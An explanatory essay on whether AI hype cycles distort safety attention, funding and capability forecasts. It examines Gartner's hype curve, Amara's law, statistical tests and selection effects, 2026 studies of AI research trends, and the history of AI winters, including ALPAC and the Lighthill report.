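# Do AI hype cycles distort safety attention, safety funding and capability forecasts?

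## Hype cycles, and what it would mean for them to distort judgement

A hype cycle is a claimed sequence in which expectations of a technology rise too high, collapse, and then recover to a realistic level. People have long described artificial intelligence this way, but the events of 20 November 2026 showed how awkward the description can be. AI shares fell so steeply that day that the Nasdaq composite, an American share index weighted towards technology companies, lost 5.3% (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026). On the same day, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Williams wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof by working with Claude, the AI model of his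 employer, Anthropic.

### Gartner's curve

The phrase "hype cycle" comes from business advice. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner, drew the cycle as a curve in a 1995 report, *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. In *After Hype* (2026), Pollock and Williams report that she told them she first meant it as a warning to buyers, who tended to rush in before anyone had learned from the early failures. The names of the stages draw partly on John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*.

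Gartner now describes five phases. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, attached rough adoption figures to the later ones.

1. Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: success stories circulate, along with plenty of failures. Sellers multiply, but most companies only watch.
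3. Trough of Disillusionment: trials fail, the press turns hostile and then loses interest, and some suppliers merge or close.
4. Slope of Enlightenment: better products appear and more companies run pilots. At the start of this phase often far fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted the technology.
5. Plateau of Productivity: mainstream adoption takes off, at roughly 30% of the intended users.

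Linden and Fenn estimate that a technology with few obstacles takes five to eight years to move through the hype cycle. Slow ones take a decade or two. A few fast ones, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough.

The axes of the hype cycle chart have changed over time. The horizontal axis was maturity in 2003 and is time in later versions, though a technology can spend years without maturing. The vertical axis is more of a problem. It used to be visibility, or roughly how much people talk about a technology, and is now expectations, or how much they think the technology will do. Fenn made the shape by joining a bell curve for enthusiasm and disappointment to an S-curve for performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. So the left half of the line follows people's moods and the right half follows the technology, with no common unit. Linden and Fenn acknowledged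 this, attributing the first rise mainly to media speculation and the second to better performance and growing adoption.

Gartner's analysts agree among themselves where to place a technology on the hype cycle curve, without a formula. They go mostly by the volume of hype when a technology is young and by its maturity and adoption later. Pollock and Williams interviewed analysts about this process. Each dot on a chart has an owner, who defends its position against colleagues, and one analyst estimated that 50 or 60 people argue over a chart. The analysts use financial forecasts, briefings from sellers, conversations with clients, press coverage and even Google Trends, and one of them called the final placement a "judgment call".

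Another analyst said that dots never move backwards, because moving one back would mean admitting a mistake. (Gartner broke this rule in 2024, when it moved two AI entries, edge AI and cloud AI services, back to earlier positions.) The rule matters when using the charts as evidence, because if analysts place dots on a line that already has a trough and only move them forward, every technology that stays on the chart long enough will appear to pass through a trough.

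Linden and Fenn did not expect AI to follow the standard path. They listed it among the "phoenix" technologies, which repeatedly cycle between enthusiasm and disillusionment, and they thought science-fiction fascination with AI had run far ahead of what it could do. AI has also gone through "AI winters", periods when research funding and interest shrank after expectations were disappointed. The Trough of Disillusionment is a low point in expectations, and it becomes a winter only if money and researchers also leave.

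### Five quantities under one word

People discussing AI hype often conflate five quantities. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Expectations are what people think it will do or earn. Investment is the money put into building it. Adoption is how widely and intensively people and organisations use it. Safety attention is the time and priority that officials, media, researchers and the public give to risks from AI.

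AI capability can be measured separately from expected profit. Alpöge wrote his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language for mathematical arguments that a computer can check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that within about a day, dozens of people had compiled the proof's 17 million lines of code and several independent programs had confirmed it. This result is evidence about capability, and it would have been the same in a rising market. A share price is evidence about expected profit, which can fall because competitors cut prices or the company overspends, even while its products improve.

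An invented example makes the separation plainer. Suppose several companies sell AI tools for accountants, and someone keeps count for two years.

| Quantity | Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Length of task the best tool completes half the time, by year's end | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Expectations | What buyers predicted for that figure in January | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Investment | New money for the makers | $10 billion | $6 billion |
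| Adoption | Share of accounting firms using a tool | 5% | 12% |
| Safety attention | Parliamentary hearings on the harm such tools could do | 6 | 2 |

Year 2 was a bust for expectations and investment, but the best tool could handle tasks three times as long as in year 1, and more than twice as many firms used these tools. Buyers' expectations also became more accurate, with their error falling from seven hours to one. The fall in the number of parliamentary hearings is troubling. If mistakes do more harm when the tools take on longer jobs in more firms, parliament had more reason to hold hearings in year 2 than in year 1.

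Gartner (2026) reported in October that investment in AI remained strong while returns were uneven. Only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, but more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner also expects companies to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Whether agents are "in the trough" therefore depends on which of these figures is used.

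Attention can also go to the wrong thing. Pollock and Williams note that industrial robots dominated public and political debate about automation in the 1980s. Programmable logic controllers, which run factory machinery and are harder to picture than robots, arguably changed industry more, but hardly anyone outside industry noticed them.

### When a wrong belief is a distorted one

Distortion is a gap between what people believe, fund or attend to and what the evidence available at the time warranted. The outcome of a forecast therefore doesn't settle whether it was distorted. Suppose a forecaster says in January that an AI system has an 80% chance of passing a certain exam by December, and it fails. We learn very little about the forecaster from this, because one in five such forecasts should fail. If the evidence in January supported 80%, the forecast wasn't distorted. A colleague who gave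 the system no chance because AI was out of fashion would have been right about the result, but their judgement would still have been distorted.

Nobody can look up what the evidence warranted, so any test for distortion needs a stand-in. One is a simple rule that anyone could have applied at the time, such as extending the trend in test scores published by then. If forecasters did worse than the rule for years, and always erred in the same direction, that begins to look like distortion.

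Predictable changes in a forecast are one sign of distorted judgement. A person who expects to raise her estimate next year should raise it now. Her forecast may still change a lot as news comes in, but it should not follow a pattern she could have foreseen. If expectations followed Gartner's curve regularly enough for companies to plan by it, people at the peak would be too hopeful, and people in the trough too gloomy, given the evidence they already had. Irregular booms and slumps don't imply such errors, because they may only reflect good news followed by bad.

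That logic applies to beliefs, but less neatly to attention, since newspapers reasonably write more about a thing while it is new. Funding can be distorted without any error of judgement. A donor whose shares have halved may give less to safety research even though her beliefs haven't changed. If the evidence of risk called for more spending, the shortfall is still a distortion in what society funds.

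### Amara's law

Amara's law is the observation that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, an American researcher who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. The law differs from Gartner's curve, though writers often treat them as the same idea, because it compares forecasts with outcomes and can hold even if nobody's mood changes.

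In a made-up example, a firm buys software that saves 2 hours of work a week in its first year, and the saving doubles every year after that. The manager had expected it to save 10 hours a week in the first year and 10 more each year after that.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours she expected | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Hours saved | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

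One steady forecast is too high for five years and then too low. There is no peak in it and no trough.

But suppose the manager loses heart in year 3. She has 8 hours where she expected 30, so she concludes that the software gains her a little under 3 hours a year and lowers her forecast for year 6 to 16 hours. She will actually get 64. Her original forecast for year 6 was off by only 4 hours. The new one is much worse because she lowered the rate of growth, when her mistake was to assume that the growth was linear.

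It is unclear whether the new forecast is distorted or just wrong. She had the figures 2, 4 and 8, and her straight line doesn't reflect the doubling they suggest. But three figures are thin evidence of doubling, and many things that start this way soon flatten out. A fair forecast in year 3 would have been a wide range that included 64. Amara's law is a rule of thumb and guarantees nothing about the long run, and the technologies that bring it to mind are mostly ones that succeeded.

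### Expectations that help to fulfil themselves

The manager's forecast had no effect on her software. Sociologists who study technological expectations argue that expectations generally do affect a technology, because they steer money and work. Harro van Lente, whose research Pollock and Williams build on, described a cycle of promises and requirements. Someone makes a broad promise about a technology and attracts interest. Funders, users and regulators turn the promise into specific requirements and judge progress against them. Depending on the results, the promoters strengthen the promise, qualify it or drop it, and the cycle repeats. Meanwhile, the promise has justified spending before there was a product, given researchers a direction, and let organisations plan around one another.

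Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is one of the cases in this literature. Early promises helped create a research field and its first companies. The 2010 Nobel Prize for graphene research then revived interest and brought new money and new promises. Gartner's charts can also affect where money goes. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that large American banks would decide how to spend their innovation budgets partly by looking at the charts.

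Forecasts can cause the outcomes they predict, which complicates any test of distortion. If funders decide that a line of research is finished and stop paying for it, the research ends. Their forecast was then accurate, even if they had no good evidence for it. Some inflated promises also come true because people with money believed them.

Pollock and Williams are wary of overstating how strong the effect is. Critics point out that the theory does not explain why some promises come true and others lapse, and that much of the support for it comes from case studies that take the vision's success for granted. There has been very little study of the reverse effect, in which calling a technology overhyped deprives it of support, although this effect would matter most in a slump.

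### Three questions

Asking whether hype cycles distort judgement about AI means asking three things:

- Does the cycle exist? That is, do technologies, and AI in particular, go through the rise, collapse and recovery that Gartner draws?
- Does disappointment change forecasts, funding and policy?
- Does disappointment make people misjudge the rate of progress?

These questions can have different answers. Even if there is no regular hype cycle, a single bad year for AI companies could still wipe out safety researchers' budgets. Governments might turn their attention away from AI risk after a slump, and they would be right to if the slump came with real evidence that the systems were less capable than they had thought. Misjudged progress is the hardest of these to establish, because it requires dated predictions, test results from the same dates, and an honest estimate of what a careful person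 would have concluded from those results at the time.

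## Whether technologies really follow the hype curve

Most technologies don't follow the hype curve. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) estimated that "maybe a fifth" of technologies go through the whole sequence, from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Researchers who count newspaper articles or internet searches have found the curve for some technologies and quite different shapes for others. All of these tests have faults, and the faults don't all bias the results in the same direction.

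David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain technology, traces the hype curve to an article that Howard Fosdick published in Enterprise Systems Journal in 1992, three years before Fenn's report. Fosdick drew a curve in which publicity for an innovation peaked well before the innovation was useful to a company's IT department. He admitted that he had no measurements to support it, and he didn't assume that every innovation with a peak would prove useful. Gartner's version adds a recovery, so there are two claims to test, first that enthusiasm comes too early and then falls, and second that the technology later recovers. The second claim needs much more evidence, because many things that people lose interest in never recover.

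### Tests on Gartner's own charts

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed Gartner's old charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) after finding nobody who had already done so. The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had varied outcomes. Object-oriented programming is now commonplace, emergent computing has disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which looked almost finished then, took decades longer. Mullany concluded, in a passage that Gerard quotes, that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He thinks people believe otherwise because they remember old predictions as better than they were and forget the technologies that failed.

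The Economist extended this work using Gartner's data and its own calculations. In addition to the one-in-five figure for technologies that complete the cycle, it estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. British railways followed the curve. Their shares crashed in the 19th century, and the companies then built the network with money they had raised during the mania. The internet did much the same after 2000. But cloud computing, solar power and social media grew without a general bust. Web3 (a plan to rebuild internet services on blockchains), 3D printers for the home and carbon nanotubes fell into the trough and haven't recovered.

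If 20 of every 100 technologies complete the cycle, and those 20 are the four in ten that recover from the trough, then 50 entered the trough and 30 stayed there. The other 50 never had a trough, perhaps because they caught on smoothly or never attracted much excitement. Both estimates are rough, but together they suggest that only a minority of technologies complete the full cycle, even among those Gartner thought worth charting.

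In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found incongruities in Gartner's reports. They would keep the idea of hype but not necessarily Gartner's model, and they suggest that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within the life-cycle models they already use.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies and reports that most of them moved through all five of Gartner's stages. This is hard to reconcile with The Economist's figure of one in five. The difference may lie in which technologies are counted. Gartner's analysts almost never move a technology backwards, so a researcher who looks mainly at technologies with long records will find that most follow the curve, but one who counts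 every technology that ever appeared, including those that dropped out, will find that few do.

Technologies that drop off the charts are hard to count, because a technology can leave when it fails, when everyone uses it, or when the analysts rename it. Gerard points out that the smartphone appeared on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2006, apparently without ever having had a peak. Suppose a chart lists "neural networks" for three years, then "deep learning" for five, then "generative AI". A literal count would give two technologies that disappeared and one still moving along the curve, while an engineer would probably see one line of work that kept growing. Mullany's remark that an "alarming number of technology trends are flashes in the pan", which The Economist quotes with approval, therefore partly reflects how often Gartner changes its labels.

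Analysts use their judgement to place each technology on the curve, and they already have its shape in mind. A test based on the charts therefore can't separate how technologies behave from how analysts tend to place them. Ethan Mollick, who studies technology in business at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the placements "vibe-based data".

The curve also has no time limit. Linden and Fenn thought five to eight years normal. Gartner now gives three to five years as common, and adds that "some fall off along the way". Mark Raskino, who wrote Gartner's book on the subject with Fenn, says in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years, and that customer relationship management took about 20. If we allow 30 years, almost nothing on the charts has had time to fail. The lack of a time limit also weakens the critics' case,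 because some of the six in ten that haven't risen again fell only recently, and a few may yet come back.

### Counts of articles, searches and tweets

Other researchers have measured hype by counting something rather than relying on Gartner's judgement. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, counted New York Times articles about internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance and need less extreme cold than other superconductors). The three curves differed dramatically. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, recount that coverage of gene therapy took twenty years to peak and that a second peak was more than 20% higher than the first, whereas Gartner's curve never rises above its first peak after the trough.

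Van Lente and colleagues picked three hypes to study why hypes differ, but a sample of hypes can't show how common hype is. Rantanen's Finnish master's thesis, *Hype cycle detection for certain waste management technologies* (2016), did better by starting with 16 technologies and concepts from one industry, such as landfill gas and waste incineration, whether or not anybody had ever been excited about them. He collected press articles from the United States, Germany and Brazil, from the earliest available up to March 2015. The database held too few Brazilian articles to show any trend. Two of the 16 strongly resembled the hype curve in the United States, and a different two did in Germany.

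The difference between the two countries counts against the hype curve more than the low number of matches does. A waste incinerator works about as well in the United States as in Germany, so if the curve came from people discovering what a technology can really do, the same technologies should have shown it in both countries. Rantanen's result looks more like the effect of national press and politics, or of chance, since only two of the 16 irregular lines resembled the curve.

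Some technologies do go through a rise and fall in attention. German-language newspapers wrote more and more about stationary fuel cells, which supply heat and power to buildings, until 2001, when the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung alone ran 120 articles on fuel cells. By comparison, it ran 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Coverage then fell, and people expected less of particular products, but they didn't give up the larger vision of a cleaner energy supply. Development work went on much as before, and institutions created during the hype gave the field some stability.

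*Technological hype and disappointment* (Bakker and Budde, 2012) found that disappointment with hydrogen and fuel cells mostly affected settings where nobody had turned the high hopes into stable institutions and long-term commitments. *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) found that organisations also differed in how they responded. So even where a technology follows the first half of the curve, the curve is a poor guide to what the people working on it will do next.

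The type of technology also matters. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares hybrid cars with fuel-cell cars. Backers of a technology that needs new infrastructure have a strong reason to raise expectations, because nobody will build hydrogen stations unless they believe in fuel-cell cars. Hybrids use ordinary petrol stations, so their backers have less reason to do this. Even so, search traffic for hybrid cars showed a positive hype curve and a negative one after the cars' introduction and early growth. This is about the most favourable result for Gartner in this literature, but it concerns a single product that succeeded.

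All these counts measure attention rather than expectations. If a patient dies in a gene therapy trial, articles about the death raise the count, and a researcher who treats the count as a measure of hype will think hopes are rising. Shi and Herniman describe a better approach by Alkemade and Suurs, who collected several thousand public statements about emerging fuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and sorted them by whether they promised good or bad performance. The positive statements followed something like a hype curve, far more closely than the negative ones did. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, similarly coded the content of 208 articles on AI from three leading American newspapers, but the articles cover only the year before generative AI took off, which is too short a period to test a cycle.

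Truong tried to test the hype cycle directly on generative AI. He gathered tweets from the first 100 days after ChatGPT's release that mentioned ChatGPT, Bing AI or Microsoft Office Copilot, and used a program to score each one from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The average score rose to about 0.37 around day 30, dropped to about 0.24 a month later, and settled near 0.27 in the third month. Truong reads this as a peak, a trough and the start of a plateau, and concludes that generative AI followed the hype cycle.

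The evidence is much too thin to support that. Average sentiment fell by only 0.13 on a two-point scale, and the average tweet was still favourable in the supposed trough. Three monthly averages in random order would come out as high, low, middle one time in six. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in the third month, so the later tweets are partly about another product. Gartner measures the cycle in years, so it can hardly have finished by the following March.

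Shi and Herniman do offer a reason to expect the hype cycle's shape. When a technology is new, people know little about it and rely on emotional appeals, which catch on and fade quickly. Reasoned expectations form more slowly, as prototypes and prices appear. Adding a brief surge of emotion to a slow rise in reasoned belief gives something like the hype cycle. To test this, they interviewed experts about impact investing, which aims to do social good as well as earn a return, and coded the events the experts recalled from 2005 to 2018. Emotional optimism peaked around 2009 and then subsided, while reasoned expectations rose steadily. But these are memories, some more than ten years old, and Mullany worried that people reshape their memories of technology to make a good story.

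### How chance alone can draw the curve

Choosing technologies because they were once famous is enough to produce a fall in attention, even if nothing about the technologies changes. For example, suppose 20 technologies each have a steady attention level of 50 on some scale, but erratic news coverage makes each year's figure vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 20, independently of the year before. The technology people discussed most this year will probably have a lower figure next year, because its expected figure is still 50.

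Suppose each of 20 technologies gets a new attention score every year, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The largest of 20 such draws lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the year's most discussed technology scores about 50 + 1.87 × 20, or 87. Its expected score the next year is 50, like every other technology's. A journalist who follows it sees attention drop by more than 40% and writes about disillusionment, although nobody has become disillusioned.

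Real attention carries over from one year to the next, which makes the illusion more convincing. Suppose that half of any departure from 50 persists into the following year, while the overall spread stays the same.

| | Top year | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | 87 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half carries over | 87 | 69 | 59 | 55 |

The second row shows a long, believable decline. Even the recovery can come from noise. In the version without carry-over, the famous technology's worst score in the five years after its top year is the lowest of five draws, which averages about 27, and later scores return to about 50. The technology's score therefore goes from 50 to 87, down to 27 and back up to 50, forming a peak, a trough and a plateau even though nothing happened to the technology.

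A better test is to choose technologies before anyone knows which will become famous, and then follow all of them. Rantanen's thesis comes closest to this, and he found few cycles. Noise doesn't explain every fall. The Economist notes that 135 big internet companies failed when the dotcom market crashed in 2000, which random variation in newspaper coverage can't explain. But because some fall from a peak is expected by chance, a fall is evidence for the hype cycle only if it is larger than chance would produce or comes with separate signs that people changed their minds.

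Hype-type curves can also arise without hype. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) describes a very simple mathematical model of research impact, measured by papers and patents, that generates such curves. The paper offers this as theoretical support for Gartner's curve, but it also shows that the shape alone is weak evidence of hype. In an invented example, scientists publish 10, 40, 20, 10 and 10 papers on a new material over five periods, as they answer their questions and move on. Companies take out 0, 0, 5, 30 and 45 patents over the same periods, as engineers get started. The totals of 10, 40, 25, 40 and 55 peak, dip and then recover.

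### Evidence from 2026

Several works from 2026 look for cycles in AI research itself. *Paper Espresso* (2026) sorts research topics into Gartner's five phases with a formula based on each topic's share of papers, so other people can check the results. For instance, a topic is in the trough if its share is below about 65% of its highest level and shows no sign of recovering. By this formula, AI agents are at the peak, while large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are in the trough.

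But the number of papers on LLMs was still growing. Suppose 600 of 1,000 AI papers in one year are about LLMs, and a few years later 700 of 2,000 are. The share has fallen from 60% to 35%, which is 58% of its peak, so the formula puts LLMs in the trough even though researchers wrote 100 more papers about them. In many of the other 1,300 papers, researchers may well rely on LLMs without naming them as the subject, just as someone writing about websites doesn't say the paper is about the internet.

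*Paper Espresso* also reports that the median topic takes eight months to reach its highest share and then one month to fall to half of it. The noise example would lead us to expect this pattern even without a real boom and bust. The calculation includes topics with as few as 15 papers, which over eight months is about two a month. Such a topic might by chance get five papers in one month, and would probably get two again in the next.

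*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) tracks scientists' use of individual models. Use rises and then falls, peaking on average 3.58 years after a model's release (95% confidence interval 3.30 to 3.87). Formal tests support this inverted U, and the peak has come earlier for newer models, moving from 4.0 years after release to 2.0. The decline is likely caused by newer models displacing older ones, so use of any one model could fall while scientists' overall use of LLMs grows, as Myspace declined while social media grew.

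*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), the broadest of these studies, tracks the number of ideas that researchers actively used over 36 years of computer science. After a breakthrough, the number rises towards a ceiling, then drops instead of levelling off. The drop was modest after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and severe after the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. In LLM research, the number has begun to bend downward since 2022 while the expansion continues, though according to the paper the period is too short for a firm conclusion. Biology shows the same pattern after advances such as AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

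This is better evidence for some kind of cycle than anything on Gartner's charts, but the cycle differs somewhat from Gartner's because its rounds don't end in a plateau. The next breakthrough brings the recovery, and each one raises the ceiling above the last. The stock of ideas may also shrink without any disappointment, because researchers have less reason to try alternatives once a design like the Transformer works well enough to become standard. The breakthroughs were also chosen with hindsight, as the ones everybody remembers.

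Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, come at the matter from theory. Their model of a market has three quantities, supply, demand and investment, which change as follows:

- Supply grows in proportion to investment and wears away in proportion to its own size.
- Demand recovers towards a ceiling when left alone, and falls as supply meets it.
- Investment grows with sales, which depend on supply times demand, and decays otherwise.

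The model's structure resembles the equations ecologists use for predators and prey. High demand brings sales, sales bring investment, and investment brings more supply. The supply then uses up the demand, sales and investment fall, and eventually demand recovers. If investment responds strongly enough, the market never stops swinging. When Roman and Bertolotti link several technologies so that each one's growth raises the ceiling for its neighbours, the swings can become chaotic. They reproduce boom-bust patterns like those in the market for non-fungible tokens (tradable digital certificates of ownership) and argue that overinvestment could bring a new AI winter in a similar way.

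A model like this shows that busts can happen, but not that they usually do, since other settings of the same equations give steady growth. Investors in the model respond to sales, with a delay, and none of its three quantities represents mood. In the part of the model that describes technology alone, the level of a technology can stall but never falls. A slump in an AI market could therefore happen without anyone having misjudged the technology, which is another reason not to treat a falling line on a chart as evidence of disillusionment.

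### The curve as a rule of thumb

Gartner's defenders can accept most of this, because Fenn meant the curve as a warning to buyers, and a warning can be useful even if it isn't always right. Suppose that waiting two years to buy a new kind of software costs a company $1 million in lost benefits if the technology takes off smoothly, but saves it $3 million if the first products are bad. On average, waiting pays if the chance of a bad start is above one in four. A rough calculation from The Economist's figures suggests that about half of charted technologies go through a trough, so a cautious buyer would come out ahead in this example, whether or not the technology later recovered.

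To use the curve to time a purchase, a buyer needs to know where the peak is. A peak is by definition followed by a fall, but recognising one at the time is hard. Cloud computing never crashed, so a company that waited for a crash before adopting it would still be waiting. A fair test of the curve as advice would take the technologies that Gartner placed at the peak each year and ask whether buyers who held off did better than buyers who went ahead. Counting how many technologies complete all five phases doesn't show whether waiting helped buyers.

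The second half of the curve is worse as advice, because it tempts people to treat failure as a stage on the way to success. Gerard constantly saw blockchain promoters answer every setback by pointing to the upward slope ahead. He points out that during the trough there is no evidence yet that the technology will recover. Gartner's 2018 guide to the hype cycle did include a category, "obsolete before plateau", for technologies that fail in the market or lose out to something better, but the drawing still has only one line, which rises at the end.

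### What "AI is in the trough" lets one infer

Not every technology that falls into the hype cycle's trough recovers. On The Economist's figures, a technology has about a 40% chance of rising again if all we know is that it is in the trough. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a speaker places generative AI past the peak and in the trough, and adds that a technology "might actually reach" the plateau. People often draw a much stronger conclusion. The economics commentator Noah Smith, quoted in The Economist, expects AI to go "just like every other technology", with an expensive build-out, a huge bust and a slow revival.

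If six in ten technologies that enter the trough never recover, pessimists are right more often than not. They would be making a predictable mistake if the cycle were regular. A 5% chance of recovery is too low for a randomly chosen technology in the trough, but assuming that recovery always follows is much too optimistic. The base rates don't support the idea that people generally underrate a technology when it is in the trough.

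People also know more about AI than that it is in the trough. The 40% comes from a group that includes Web3 and home 3D printers, and even a little information about the technology itself should change the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of technologies that recover were still gaining users during the trough, compared with 20% of those that don't. Learning that a technology is still gaining users would then raise its chance of recovery from 40% to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%, so one fact of that kind matters more than its position on the hype curve.

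The label is even weaker evidence of capability, because Gartner places a technology on the curve partly based on press coverage and clients' questions, which don't test what an AI system can do.

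## What earlier AI booms and winters did to research and funding

According to the usual history, AI went through two winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 into the 1990s, because researchers promised too much, their systems fell short, and funders cut them off. This account fits the late 1980s fairly well but fits the 1970s badly, because the cuts in that decade fell on a few laboratories and had causes besides disappointment.

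### Machine translation and ALPAC

American defence and intelligence agencies paid for research on machine translation in the 1950s because they wanted to read Russian documents quickly. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM gave a public demonstration that newspapers covered with great excitement. The machine translated 49 hand-picked Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words.

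Ten years later its sponsors, worried about slow progress, set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government had spent about $20 million by then, and American funding dried up after the report. Here a failed promise clearly led to funding cuts, but only in one application of AI.

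ALPAC's comparison was a fair test of whether to buy the machines, but a weaker guide to whether research should continue. *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) defended later European work on machine translation on the grounds that it cost little and, though unlikely to succeed, would be very valuable if it did. If another $20 million of research had a 5% chance of producing a translator worth $1 billion, its expected return would be $50 million, so it would be worth funding even though it would probably fail.

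### The Lighthill report

The British cuts began partly with a quarrel in Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. Donald Michie ran the department, which the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science, had helped to set up. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes how the department's senior members fell out over administrative work and access to computers. Meanwhile, the council doubted that British AI was delivering what researchers had promised, and both Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for expensive American machines.

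The council asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his opinion as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found Lighthill's expenses in the archives, which listed 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of two of them, practical automation and computer models of the brain. The third was a "bridge" between them, mainly attempts to build general-purpose robots, and he thought it had achieved so little that he doubted whether AI was a single field. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities a program must search multiply with every step. If a robot has 10 choices at each step, a 5-step plan means searching 100,000 sequences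 and a 10-step plan means searching 10 billion. A program that works on a few toy blocks may therefore be useless in a factory.

The report's independence is debatable. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill guidance on what direction to take before he wrote it. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, arguing that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If Haigh is right, officials had already lost faith in that one laboratory before they commissioned the report.

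The council printed several replies alongside the survey in what became known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Michie defended his department's work, and for years afterwards he complained that Lighthill had been unqualified and hasty and had consulted too few experts abroad. However, Lighthill's list of people consulted included leading Americans such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy pointed out that Lighthill didn't refer to any specific papers. He also thought that most AI researchers wouldn't recognise their field in the three categories. The categories closely resembled a diagram of the field that Michie had drawn for the council in 1964. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, sided with Lighthill because he valued AI mainly for what it could teach people about the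 mind.

Bushell says British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly, but he gives no totals. Williams (2024) records that Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic members by 1979. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with Alvey, a £350 million government computing programme prompted by fears of Japanese competition.

Lam, a former civil servant, explained why the short Lighthill report had such a large effect. He had served on a government research board and a jury in the same period, and noticed that members of both were often unsure what to think and welcomed anybody with a strong opinion. Most people hadn't read the report, but they knew Lighthill was against AI, and this was enough to tip many separate decisions the same way. So the report could damage all three kinds of AI research, even though it praised two of them.

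### How Lighthill's verdicts aged

Lam went through the report's judgements one by one in 1990 and found more right than wrong. Several look different now.

| Problem | Lighthill in 1972 | Lam's assessment in 1990 | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading print | Good progress | Products on sale | Routine use |
| Reading handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Mostly still true | Bell Labs' digit reader went into cheque-reading machines in 1996 |
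| Recognising speech | Large sums "wholly wasted" | No product for continuous speech | Usable dictation on home computers by the end of the 1990s |
| Translating text | Poor commercial prospects | Too harsh, since several systems were on sale | Work on translation inspired the attention mechanism used in today's language models |

Lighthill's forecasts covered 25 years, to about 1997, so Lam judged them before that period had ended. The later speech programs didn't rely on the hand-written rules of grammar and meaning that AI researchers favoured in 1972. Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that IBM researchers trained theirs to guess the next word from statistics. Much of the training text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits.

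Lighthill was largely right about the methods he examined but too pessimistic about whether the problems could be solved. As Lam points out, he was also right that specialised systems would succeed before general ones. But he underestimated how much searching a program could avoid by using rules of thumb from human experts. His report may also have helped fulfil its own predictions by leaving British researchers with little money for work on robots.

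### DARPA's cuts in the 1970s

Congress had its own reasons for the cuts in the United States, which some writers also blame on Lighthill. Haigh writes that in the 1960s the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), was thought to provide over half of the world's funding for AI, mainly to MIT and Stanford. It funded well-connected groups without holding formal competitions or requiring any particular product. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 pushed the agency towards research with a military mission, four years before the council published Lighthill's report. Haigh dates the explicit ban on other research to 1973 and traces it to Vietnam-era worries about military power over universities. Legislators with that worry would have objected to open-ended AI grants even if every project had gone well.

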